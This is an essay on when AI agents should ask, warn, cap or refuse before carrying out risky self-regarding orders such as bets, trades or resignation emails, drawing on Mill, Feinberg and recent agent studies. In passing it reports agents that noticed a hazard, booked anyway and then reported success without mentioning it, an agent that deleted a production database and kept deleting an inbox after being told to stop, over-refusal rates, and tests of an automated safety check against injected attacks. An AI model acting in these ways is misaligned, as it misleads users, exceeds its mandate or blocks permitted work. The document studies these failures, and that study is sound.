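# When AI agents should pause before carrying out a user's risky instruction

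## Instructions that can harm only the person who gives them

An AI agent is a software system that acts toward a goal its user has set, where a chatbot would only produce text for the user to act on. Agents now fill in forms, order goods, move money and send messages through their users' own accounts and stored cards. Most of these errands are harmless, and some could hurt strangers. Others could badly hurt the user and nobody else, and for those a designer has to decide what the agent does before it obeys: ask, warn, cap the amount, wait, or simply act. Four instructions give the range:

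- Buy a non-refundable flight.
- Send a resignation email to the user's employer.
- Put $40,000 into options, contracts that can lose their whole value by a fixed date.
- Stake £500 on a match.

Each of these instructions has a commit point, the last step before an action takes effect, such as pressing "pay" or "send". Stopping before that step does almost no harm. Afterward, whether anything can be undone depends partly on the airline, the employer, the market or the bookmaker.

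### Where the category frays

A self-regarding instruction is one whose foreseeable harm falls only on the person who gives it. Hardly any instruction meets that definition perfectly. In *Legal Paternalism*, an article on when the state may protect people from themselves, Joel Feinberg (1971) used a looser standard, which covers conduct that is "primarily and directly" self-regarding and affects others only remotely. He added that if self-regarding conduct can't be distinguished from conduct that affects others, the problem of paternalism disappears, because every restriction would then protect somebody else.

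The $40,000 may be half a spouse's, or the user may owe it to a creditor, so losing it could harm someone else. John Stuart Mill considered this objection in *On Liberty* (1859) and granted much of it: a man who wastes his property does hurt the people who lived off it. But he argued that conduct stops being self-regarding only when it breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to particular people, such as creditors or children. The wrong is the broken duty, not the extravagance, and Mill thought it equally wrong to divert a family's money into the most prudent investment. For an agent, whether the order is self-regarding therefore depends on whose money it is, which the agent often cannot tell, and not on how risky options are.

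A resignation email may cause the employer a loss. Mill argued that people pursuing a legitimate aim often cause losses to others and are entitled to do so, as when one candidate beats the others in an examination. An employee who is free to leave is in much the same position, so the resignation can still count as self-regarding, unless the email also accuses a manager of theft.

Orders placed on behalf of someone else clearly fall outside this category. For *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks in which an agent makes a booking or similar arrangement that would harm the person it is for. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin; one page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Mei Lin takes no part in the conversation and has not accepted the risk, so the agent ought to check. In 144 judgments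 on a sample of the harmful tasks, neither of two human annotators would have done as asked.

In the same study, general-purpose open-weight and flagship models completed the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs when the hazard appeared only on screen, and in 1.1–22.0% when the user's instruction stated it. This result needs care when applied to instructions that can harm only the user. Stopping at a stated hazard is right when a booking endangers a third party. But a user who writes "I know the fare is non-refundable, buy it anyway" has stated the hazard in order to accept it. An agent that stops at every mention of danger would obstruct the users who had thought about the danger.

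### Three faults, and the case with none

When an instruction that can harm only the user goes badly, the agent may have misunderstood it. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works a web browser, to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents, including this one, by what broke down between person and system. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. The sample consists of publicly reported failures and includes chatbots and image tools as well as agents that act alone, so it shows that such overreach recurs but not how often.

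The user may have made a mistake. He may have typed £500 instead of £50, chosen a flight in the wrong month, or believed that the fare was refundable. In each case the instruction doesn't match what he wants, and telling him plainly what is about to happen would usually correct the mistake. Feinberg gives the extreme example of a man who puts arsenic on his scrambled eggs because he thinks it is table salt.

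The remaining fault is harder to detect. The user meant the order and knew the facts, but gave it while angry at a manager, drunk, or trying to win back the afternoon's losses, and will later regret it. The agent may have contributed to that state. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, uses the category "action distortion potential" for exchanges that could lead a user to act, or an AI to act for them, in ways that do not express the user's own values. An evening of a chatbot agreeing with every complaint about the manager could fit that description.

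Often, though, the user understands the risk and accepts it. In Feinberg's *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, which reprints his 1971 argument, a patient called Roe asks a doctor for a drug that will probably damage his health, and says the pleasure is worth it to him. Feinberg found this the most troublesome of his cases, because Roe is neither ignorant nor plainly irrational. Mill would add that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is desirable to them, or at least endurable.

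Feinberg lists five things to weigh in judging whether a risk is reasonable:

1. how probable the harm is;
2. how serious it would be;
3. how probable it is that the risk achieves its aim;
4. how much that aim is worth to the person;
5. whether a less risky route exists.

An agent with market data or betting odds could estimate the probabilities, perhaps better than its user, and could search for a safer alternative. But it can learn only from the user how much the aim is worth to them. Someone who bets £500 on a match may be paying for an evening they have looked forward to for a month, and a traveller who buys a non-refundable fare may prefer the saving to the flexibility.

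A considered bet differs from a drunken one in how the person chose to place it. Regret doesn't distinguish them, since someone who thought about a bet for a week and lost may regret it as much as someone who placed it drunk. But an agent sees little of how the person chose. A considered bet, a drunken one and a typing mistake can all reach it as the same short sentence.

### Checking a choice and overruling it

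Mill's harm principle permits society to coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. When conduct concerns only the person himself, others may advise him, try to persuade him or avoid him. In *On Liberty*, Mill gives the example of a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that anyone may seize him and turn him back without truly infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall in the water. If the bridge only might be unsafe, others may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

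An agent is seldom in the position of Mill's passer-by. None of the four instructions leads to certain ruin, and the agent has time to warn the user before it presses "pay". Mill would therefore allow the agent only to warn, unless the user is in no condition to reflect. That exception is important for late-night bets and angry letters, but an agent has only weak evidence of a user's condition through a text box.

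Feinberg argued that voluntariness comes in degrees and that ignorance, compulsion, excitement, alcohol and immaturity all reduce it. If a man raises an ax to chop off his own hand, a bystander may stop him by force, because hardly anyone would choose that with a clear mind. The intervention is temporary, and its purpose is "to determine whether the choice really is his," not whether it is wise. The stronger the presumption that the choice is not voluntary, the more thorough the inquiry may be. Once the person has shown that he is informed and competent, he may go ahead.

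The presumption that a user is not thinking clearly grows stronger the odder the choice would be for a calm and informed person. The size of the possible loss matters only to the extent that it makes the choice odder. Feinberg thought smoking was an unreasonable risk but not strong evidence of impaired judgment, since many ordinary people take that risk knowingly. By the same reasoning, a bet on a match raises little suspicion in itself, but a £500 bet from someone who normally stakes £5 raises more.

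The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls this view soft paternalism: interference is justified only to establish whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. Hard paternalists would sometimes also stop the traveller who knows the bridge is unsafe. They have a case, because people act on passing desires and under manipulation, and they discount the future in ways they themselves disapprove of. The entry gives a contractual version of this argument, in which people who know they have these weaknesses would agree in advance to a seat belt requirement. For an AI agent, this argument best supports limits that the user has actually agreed to. Such limits are not paternalistic under the entry's definition, which requires interference without the person's consent.

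Mill and Feinberg disagree about measures that only make a thing harder to do. Mill accepted a label on poison, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle, but he held that a tax meant solely to make alcohol harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree. Feinberg thought the state might be justified in making smoking more difficult or less attractive without banning it. A designer who adds a delay to every bet, without asking whether the bettor is in any doubt, can therefore cite Feinberg in support, but not Mill.

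Both men wrote mainly about the state, and a company that declines to place a bet is not punishing the customer. Mill let private people avoid conduct they thought foolish, and a friend may refuse to take the stake to the bookmaker. But a provider's rule applies to every customer at once, so it has the weakness Mill saw in public interference. It rests on general presumptions, which people who know little about the individual case are prone to misapply. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents owe their users the kind of loyalty a trustee owes, but it too does not give them a right to overrule users. It would weigh how severe and likely a harm is and whether it is confined to the individual, and it describes the agent as an adviser who respects the user's autonomy.

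### The instruments

An agent can intervene in seven ways. All but cancellation are forms of friction, meaning they make an action slower or harder to complete. The table lists them from least to most intrusive for the user.

| Instrument | What happens | What it takes from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Later cancellation | The user undoes the deal afterwards, sometimes under a withdrawal right, a legal right to cancel within a set time without giving a reason | Nothing at the time of the order |
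| Warning | The agent states the danger and leaves the choice alone | A moment's attention |
| Intent check | The agent asks whether this is the action the user meant | An answer |
| Deliberation check | The agent asks whether the user, correctly understood, really wants to go ahead | An answer, and some patience with being second-guessed |
| Cap | The agent will not go above a set amount | Every choice above that amount |
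| Waiting period | A compulsory delay separates the request from its execution | Time, and any price or chance that lapses meanwhile |
| Refusal | The agent does not act | The agent's help, though the user may still act by hand |

The order is approximate. Delaying a resignation letter overnight usually does little harm, but the same delay can change the price of an options trade enough to make it a different trade, and a bet delayed until the match is over can't be placed. A spending cap restricts the user far less if the user set it in a mandate (a recorded authorization of what the agent may spend, on what, with whom and until when) than if the provider imposed the same figure.

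The listed measures fall on different sides of Feinberg's distinction. The two checks test whether a choice is the user's own, while refusing a calm and informed user overrules them. Waiting periods and caps can do either. An hour's delay that lets a drunk user sober up helps show whether the choice is their own, but a fixed cap that no explanation can lift overrules the user.

### What changes when software acts

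A person who books a flight by hand picks the date from a calendar, sees the total, scrolls past the fare conditions and looks for her card. Each step gives her a chance to notice the wrong month or lose interest, even though most of the steps were not designed to protect her. When an agent does the booking, she may see only the request and the receipt. The tasks in SEAM give an idea of how many steps can fall between the two, since even the shortest route through one of them takes 10 to 12.

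Speed removes another safeguard, the user's chance to intervene. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, and another agent that kept deleting a user's inbox despite repeated commands to stop. A sequence of trades could likewise continue before the user managed to stop it. More generally, the researchers find that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between points of user involvement. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so the same model can be easy to interrupt in one product and nearly impossible in another.

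The safeguards are hard to restore when an agent takes many actions. A person who places one trade can read one confirmation, but an agent may reach dozens of such commit points in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues describe practitioners who often have to choose between letting the agent run to the end and approving every step. If the agent runs to the end, the user discovers mistakes only after they have taken effect. Approving every step gives the user back much of the work they wanted to hand over.

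Users who no longer see the pages themselves depend on the agent to pass on what they contain, and Zhou and colleagues found that it often does not. Their agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led there. Models that reason in writing before they act often noted the conflict, confirmed the booking anyway, and then reported success without mentioning it. For one DeepSeek model, the conflict appeared in the reasoning of 81–87% of the harmful runs. When the researchers replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the facts on screen affected the action somewhat less often. Proprietary models did much better on the harmful tasks, with rates of 3.6% or below, though three of the five configurations achieved this partly by also leaving harmless work undone. The tasks concern third parties, so the rates do not transfer directly to a user's own purchases. The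 budget result is the closest comparison, and it gives little reason to assume that an agent will tell the user when the small print says "non-refundable".

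## What today's agents do before they buy, send or pay

An agent's behavior at a commit point depends largely on rules its developer wrote in advance. It takes some actions immediately, asks the user about others and refuses a few. OpenAI explained the reasoning behind its first set of rules in January 2025, when it released Operator, the agent that bought the $31 eggs. Agents can now do much more while the user is away, and the rules have changed with them.

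### OpenAI's rules of 2025

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) separates tasks from actions. A task is what the user wants, such as a new pair of shoes, and the actions are the steps toward it, such as searching, going to the checkout and paying. OpenAI rated both by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. It trained Operator to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades.

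On certain websites, such as email services, Operator also ran in watch mode, which paused the task whenever the user became inactive or left the page and let them resume it when they returned. ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's functions in July 2025, turned watch mode on when it entered an email or banking account and kept it on for the rest of the task, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Watch mode makes it likely that someone is present but can't confirm that they are reading the screen. A user who notices the wrong name in the address field can still stop the agent.

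The Operator policy puts harm to the user and harm to others on one scale, and gives users no extra freedom to risk their own money. Operator refused to buy shares with a user's savings, however well the user understood the risk. On Feinberg's view, that overrules a choice that is the user's to make. But OpenAI had other grounds for refusing. It presented the refusals as a decision for an early stage of the product, and its usage rules objected to automating decisions in fields such as stock trading. The risk that an unreliable agent might type the wrong amount is a fair reason to refuse for now. The objection to automated decisions is weaker when the user has already picked the share and the amount, because the agent then only enters the order.

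Confirmations were mainly meant to catch the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled ordinary errands and found 13 errors. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a food order with the wrong item and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards, primarily confirmations, cut the risk by about 90%.

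In one of the card's examples, Operator drafts an email and asks the user whether to send it. This checks the user's intent and would catch a wrong recipient, but an employee who had dictated a resignation in a rage would probably just say yes.

### What a recall of 91% measures

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent asks the user before acting and whether it refuses when it should. The July 2025 results are a useful baseline. For two of the tests, the system card also gives figures for Operator running on the earlier models GPT-4o and o3.

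| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when it should, across all relevant actions | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Asks before completing a financial transaction | – | – | 100.0% |
| Asks before sending a high-stakes message | – | – | 99.9% |
| Refuses disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling | – | – | 97.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89.0% |

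The first three rows report recall, the share of the cases needing a question in which the agent asked one:

recall = needed questions the agent asked ÷ all questions that were needed

If 100 actions in a test require confirmation and the agent asks before 91 of them, its recall is 91%. OpenAI says the 91.0% figure is too low because the test was at fault in many of the recorded failures.

Needless questions don't lower an agent's recall. Suppose the same agent also interrupts the user 900 times over harmless clicks. Its recall is still 91%, but only 91 of its 991 questions, about 9%, were worth asking. Statisticians call this share precision, and the card does not give it for confirmations. An agent that asked before every click would have 100% recall, but its users would soon stop reading the questions.

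Recall also doesn't measure what the agent tells the user when it asks for confirmation. "Shall I complete the booking?" counts as a confirmation even if the agent doesn't mention that the fare is non-refundable, so a user who believes he can cancel would not learn from the question that he can't.

The refusal figures have the same gap, since an agent that refused everything would also score 100%. OpenAI did measure needless refusals for Operator, which avoided them 55% of the time on OpenAI's standard tests of chat requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately tuned the first release to be cautious. The tests covered conversation, not purchases, so they show only that a strict agent can refuse many harmless requests.

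ChatGPT agent correctly refused 89.0% of the high-stakes account-transfer tasks, compared with 98% for its predecessor, Operator on o3. However, if the 100% recall for financial transactions held in practice, the agent would normally still have asked the user before making a transfer it had failed to refuse.

AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside survey of the product's controls, records that the agent could ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, go ahead if the user didn't answer. For a payment, an agent should treat silence as a no, since the user may have put the phone down.

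### ChatGPT Work asks, but no longer needs an audience

OpenAI's help page for an older product, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a cloud browser. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and the task stopped if a site required either. By November, OpenAI had revised the page. According to the new version, the browser works on sites where the user has signed in, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation before any action, such as booking or paying, that could be hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment.

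This rule would cover the non-refundable flight, both as a payment and as something hard to reverse. The resignation email fits less obviously, but OpenAI has a more explicit list for the browser built into its desktop app. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before it makes a purchase, sends a message on the user's behalf, deletes data, changes account permissions or shares personal information. It asks again right before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Text on a website cannot count as the user's approval.

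By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser also asks the user before it opens a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT approve sites that look safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. With either setting, ChatGPT still asks before making a payment. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, an independent review, describes the same separation between access to a site and consent to a consequential action. This separation is sensible because trusting an airline's website does not mean agreeing to every fare on it.

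The largest change since 2025 is that the user no longer has to watch the agent's routine steps. Watch mode stopped the agent when the user looked away, but the cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. The confirmation therefore matters more, since it may be the first thing the user has seen of the task in an hour. Neither current help page reports how often ChatGPT asks when it should, so the 2025 percentages can't be assumed to hold for the new product.

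### Anthropic replaces the question with a check

Anthropic has gone further in removing routine questions. It began with Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which by default asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of these prompts, and argued that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and in a study of 1,053 paid testers only 13.6% stopped a dangerous command.

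On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. It allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. After a block, Claude looks for another route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

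The effect on an ordinary errand depends on settings that are easy to misread. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, reaches services such as email through connectors, and each tool in a connector has its own permission. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how these work in auto mode:

- A tool marked "Needs approval" runs without asking, unless the check flags the action as risky.
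- A tool marked "Always allow" runs without a question and without the check, unless the connector labels the tool as destructive.
- A tool marked "Always ask" still brings a question each time, even in the mode that skips all other approvals.

Claude may therefore send an employee's resignation letter without asking, even if the email tool is set to "Needs approval". "Always ask" suits such a letter better, but it covers only the chosen tool, so Claude may reach the same information through another one. If the user later picks "Always allow" for that tool in any chat, that choice overrides "Always ask".

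### What the check judges

In Claude Code, the check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's examples of what it targets in Cowork are data exfiltration, in which private data is sent somewhere it shouldn't go, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

The check also compares what the agent is doing with what the user asked for. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The check detected the mismatch without consulting the user. An automated check doesn't tire, so it may well catch errors of this kind better than a bored human would.

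A self-regarding instruction is a harder case because the harmful action is the one the user asked for. If a user tells Claude to buy a particular fare, buying it matches the request. The purchase might still meet the irreversibility criterion, but Claude can't tell by comparing it with the request that the user thinks the ticket is refundable, typed the wrong month, or will wish in the morning that he had waited. Claude could find that out only by asking him.

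Anthropic's evidence for auto mode excludes, by design, harm that the user explicitly requested. The company had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, rating how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is good evidence about agents that overstep, although users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

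The other tests used deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Anthropic notes that all the data in the announcement is specific to Claude Code, so it doesn't show how the check would handle a purchase such as a plane ticket.

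For work that involves money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider going back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* specifically recommends manual approval for purchases and messages, and advises against putting either into a scheduled task, which runs with nobody watching. Anthropic therefore recommends manual approval for both the flight and the resignation email, although it has just stopped making that setting the default for most users.

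The new default is reasonable in that a question people approve 97% of the time protects them little, and users can still choose the safer setting with one click. But the 97% figure comes from programmers who may face dozens of prompts a day. Someone who sees one payment question a week has had less chance to get into the habit of approving without reading. A narrower rule would keep the check for routine steps but go back to asking the user before payments and personal messages, much as OpenAI does.

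### Refusals and the gaps between products

Anthropic also lists things that Claude will not do, and the list differs by product. For Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's browser, the list has changed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited purchases, financial transactions and trades in every mode. The corresponding list in the November copy of *Use Claude in Chrome safely* includes stock trading and investment transactions but not purchases, and the same page tells users that they remain responsible for purchases made on their behalf. Anthropic may have lifted the ban or only shortened the list, so it is worth testing the ban before relying on it to stop a non-refundable booking.

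Claude can also control the desktop directly, clicking and typing in the user's own programs. In this mode it asks before using each program, and Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, training also steers Claude away from transferring funds and trading, but the company warns that these limits are not absolute. Permission to use an app is much broader than permission to take a particular action in it. A user who lets Claude into the mail program to find an invoice has not said whether it may email his employer.

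Even a fixed safeguard can depend on how the agent carries out an action. Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic says this protection does not cover desktop control, where Claude could delete the same file through an app the user has approved.

| Product | Asks the user before | Refuses or blocks | What the user can loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (2025, withdrawn) | Purchases, emails and other actions with outside effects | Gambling, account transfers | – |
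| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Bookings, payments and other commitments | Some actions, case by case | Questions about opening websites |
| Claude Cowork, auto mode | Permanent file deletion; tools set to "Always ask" | Whatever the check judges unsafe | The check itself, by choosing "Skip" |
| Claude in Chrome | Entering sensitive data, granting authorizations, opening financial sites | Trades; purchases, under the August guide | Approval of ordinary actions |
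| Claude, desktop control | Using each new app | Trading and cryptocurrency apps, by default | – |

Mistral AI, a French developer, has kept the older approach. In *Safety and approvals*, the company promises that its agent will stop and ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This covers every commit point in the four instructions, as well as many trivial ones.

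These rules mostly sort actions by type. They don't distinguish a £5 purchase from a £5,000 one, although an agent has more reason to check with the user when the amount is larger or the order is more unusual for that user. Refusals make even fewer distinctions. A ban on trading blocks a ten-pound purchase of an index fund as well as the $40,000 in options, regardless of how long the investor has thought about the decision.

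### Asking the agent itself at the commit point

A developer who wants the agent to ask the user fewer questions could instead question the agent just before it confirms. Zhou and colleagues tested this in SEAM, their study of office bookings that would harm a third party. They wrote five versions of each task, differing in one place. In one version, the hazard appears only on screen. Another is harmless, with the hot tub at 32 °C instead of 40 °C. The other three state the hazard in a sentence, which comes from the user, the requester's email, or the user's quotation of that email. The booking site's log records whether the agent confirmed, so no second model has to judge the outcome.

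For the commit-point test, the researchers took runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that had reached the review page, where the next click confirms the booking. They replayed each run in two branches, one where the agent carried on and one where it first had to say whether the action on the page should go ahead as it stood.

The question lowered harmful confirmations by 5.3 percentage points when the model acted without written reasoning (interval 2.4 to 8.5) and by 11.5 points when it reasoned first (7.4 to 15.8). It reduced completed harmless bookings by less than 3 points. In the main experiment, the same model carried out the harm in 78.0% of runs without reasoning and 51.9% with it, so a question of this kind would leave most of the harm in place.

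In harmful tasks where the decisive fact was in view, in the site's own record of the person, the agent answered that the booking should stop 29–45% of the time, and harmful confirmations fell by 17–27 points. When the agent had read the fact in an email several screens earlier, it gave that answer only 2–14% of the time. The same model and a later version could make the judgment, since they recognized 90–97% of the harmful bookings when shown all the relevant pages together and allowed to reason. But by the time they reached the last page of a task, they had mostly stopped considering earlier facts.

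An airline may state its cancellation terms beside the fare but not on the payment page, so an agent that looks only at the payment page won't know to warn the user about them. It would probably help if the agent noted such terms as it read them and used those notes before paying, both to check the purchase and to write its question to the user. SEAM did not test this, but it did test a general instruction to look out for anything on screen that made an action unsafe. That instruction reduced harmful bookings from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with it, while completion of harmless tasks fell by a few percentage points.

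The study also measured how often models stop needlessly, which OpenAI's recall figures omit. Claude Opus 5.5, run at low effort, carried out none of the harmful bookings but stopped without confirming on 20.9% of their harmless counterparts. GPT-6.1-sol, also at low effort, carried out 3.6% of the harmful bookings and stopped on 5.6% of the harmless ones. Which model is better depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with a harmful booking. An extra question is a minor inconvenience when the booking would put a pregnant client in a hot tub, but there is more reason to act when a user has read the fare conditions and wants the cheap seat. The researchers ran the models in their own test setup, so the figures do not describe the consumer apps.

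Zhou and colleagues also counted how often the agent overspent on tasks with budget limits, such as a £250 cap on a tour. When the cap appeared only on screen, the DeepSeek agent exceeded it in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with reasoning. When the user stated the cap in the instruction, the agent still exceeded it in 61.0% of runs without reasoning and 38.5% with reasoning. Stating a cap in the request is thus a weak safeguard, at least with this model. A firm limit has to be set outside the model, in the card, the account or the payment protocol, so that it holds even if the agent overlooks it.

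## Choosing between "Is this what you meant?" and "Do you want this?"

In *CHEQ*, Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) argue for a standard way to get a person's confirmation before an agent acts. In their example, a user planning a trip goes back and forth with a booking agent between business class and coach, then says "go ahead and book it." He wants coach, but the agent misreads the conversation and books business class, which he can't afford.

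An intent check would probably have caught the error, since the user would have seen "business class" and said no. It would not help a user who asked for business class and regretted it when the card bill arrived, because he would truthfully confirm that he meant business class. Only a deliberation check might help him, but it would irritate users who are happy to pay for business class.

### Slips and mistakes

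The cognitive scientist Donald Norman divides human errors into slips and mistakes. In a slip, a person has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, such as by typing £500 instead of £50. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing because of a false belief or poor judgment. People tend to notice slips more easily because the result differs from what they intended, while a mistake seems to have worked until its consequences appear.

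The business-class booking is like a slip, except that the agent made the error instead of the user. An intent check suits such errors because the user can compare the action on the screen with the one they intended. It can also correct a mistake based on a false belief if it states the relevant fact, as in "Coach, 14 May, $200, no refund. Book it?" But it finds no error when an employee dictates a resignation in a rage, because at that moment the employee means to resign.

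| | Intent check | Deliberation check |
|---|---|---|
| What is in doubt | Whether the agent has the order right | Whether the user would stand by the order after thinking about it |
| When to ask | The agent guessed a detail, a phrase has two readings, or an amount looks mistyped | The order is far from the user's own habits or plans, or the user seems in no state to reflect |
| What to say | The details that could be wrong | The reason for asking, such as "This is 100 times your usual stake. Do you still want to place it?" |
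| When to stop | Once the user has confirmed or corrected the details | After one clear answer |

An order can raise both doubts, as when someone who usually bets £5 asks for a £500 stake. The agent can't tell whether the user mistyped or decided to bet more. It should check the amount first, because that question is quicker to answer and lets the agent admit that it may have misunderstood. If the user did mean £500, the agent may have reason to ask once whether they really want the bet. Asking again after a clear yes would be pressure, and on Feinberg's view the user has by then shown that the choice is their own.

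CHEQ only checks intent. The airline's server holds the booking and sends the user to a confirmation page generated by ordinary software, not the language model. The page shows the values the airline will use, and the booking goes ahead only after the user accepts. This prevents the agent from misreporting its action. But the sample data in the draft consist of a flight number with a short description, a date and a price of $1,200. They omit the cabin, so a user who wanted coach would have to infer from the price that the agent had chosen the wrong one.

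### When an intent check is worth asking

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out when software should act, ask or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that read a person's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Acting, asking and doing nothing each have one value if the user wants the help and another if they don't. Horvitz weighted these values by the probability and chose the option with the highest expected value. This typically produces two thresholds. LookOut did nothing when the probability was below the lower one, asked when it was between them, and opened the calendar when it was above the higher one.

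LookOut had to guess whether the user wanted anything at all. An agent with an explicit order knows that much, so doing nothing is seldom the best option. Its remaining doubt is whether the action it is about to take is the right one. Four quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong;
- r, the chance that the user catches the error when asked;
- L, the loss if the wrong action goes through;
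- c, the cost of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user still misses some errors, so the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, plus the cost of the question. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the agent should ask when

p × r × L > c

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and users catch 90% of its errors when asked. Answering takes the user 30 seconds, which costs about $0.17 at $20 an hour. For a non-refundable $200 purchase, the question prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $200 = $3.60, so the agent should ask. If the user could return the item for $10, the question would save only $0.18 on average, about the same as the cost of answering.

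With the same numbers, an agent should skip the question only if p is below about 0.1% for the $200 purchase, or below about 1.9% for the $10 return. The 2% is only an illustration, and real error rates may be much higher. Operator made 13 errors on OpenAI's 100 test errands when it ran without safeguards. At that rate, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would lose the user more than about $1.40.

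The value of r, the share of errors that users catch when asked, is easier to overlook. If r were only 4%, the question about the $200 purchase would save $0.16 and cost $0.17. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 13.6% of paid testers stopped a dangerous command. Shoppers may well be more attentive, but if they caught errors at the same rate, the smallest loss worth a question would rise from about $9 to about $61. More questions could then make matters worse, because users who get used to them catch even fewer errors.

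The draft by Rosenberg and colleagues expired in April 2026, but Rosenberg and Jennings (2026) keep the idea in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*. They would require confirmation for operations that change something, such as a booking, but not for lookups. This is a sensible first filter, since L is usually small for lookups. They also claim that confirmation gives a "100% guarantee" that the system is doing what the user wants, which is true only if r is 1. The user may not read a confirmation page, even one guaranteed to show the right values.

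The downside of asking, c, also varies. Horvitz observed that an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is absorbed in something else, so LookOut waited until the user had probably finished reading a message. For a purchase, c should include the risk that the fare rises before the user answers.

A question is also worth asking only if the answer could change something. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) formally states that a question has no informational value if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its next steps. "Shall I continue?" has no such value when the user has already authorized the purchase and the question contains no detail they could correct.

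### When to question the choice itself

The rule for a deliberation check has to count people who have nothing to gain from the question. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, argued for what they called asymmetric paternalism, meaning measures that greatly help people who make errors and cost everyone else little. For an agent's question, this comparison needs four quantities:

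- q, the share of users who would regret the order;
- s, the share of those users who would stop if asked;
- R, what each of them would lose;
- b, the burden of the question on each user who would not regret the order.

The check is worth asking when

q × s × R > (1 − q) × b

Suppose 5% of users placing a certain kind of order would lose $300 and regret it, and half of them would stop if asked. Asking then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $300 = $7.50 per user. If the question burdens each of the other 95% by $2, the average cost is $1.90 per user, so the agent should ask. If the burden is $10, the average cost rises to $9.50 and it should not. The break-even burden is about $7.90.

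At $20 an hour, $2 equals six minutes of time and $10 equals half an hour. Answering a question doesn't take that long, so most of the burden must come from irritation, embarrassment or a price that changed in the meantime. This makes the estimate much less certain than the $0.17 for an intent check.

The basic rule also leaves out people who give up a good choice because they were asked about it. If one in twenty contented users gave up something worth $100 to them, the loss would be another $4.75 per user. At a burden of $2, that would reduce the net gain from $5.60 to $0.85. An intent check carries less of this risk because it gives users no reason to doubt a choice they are happy with.

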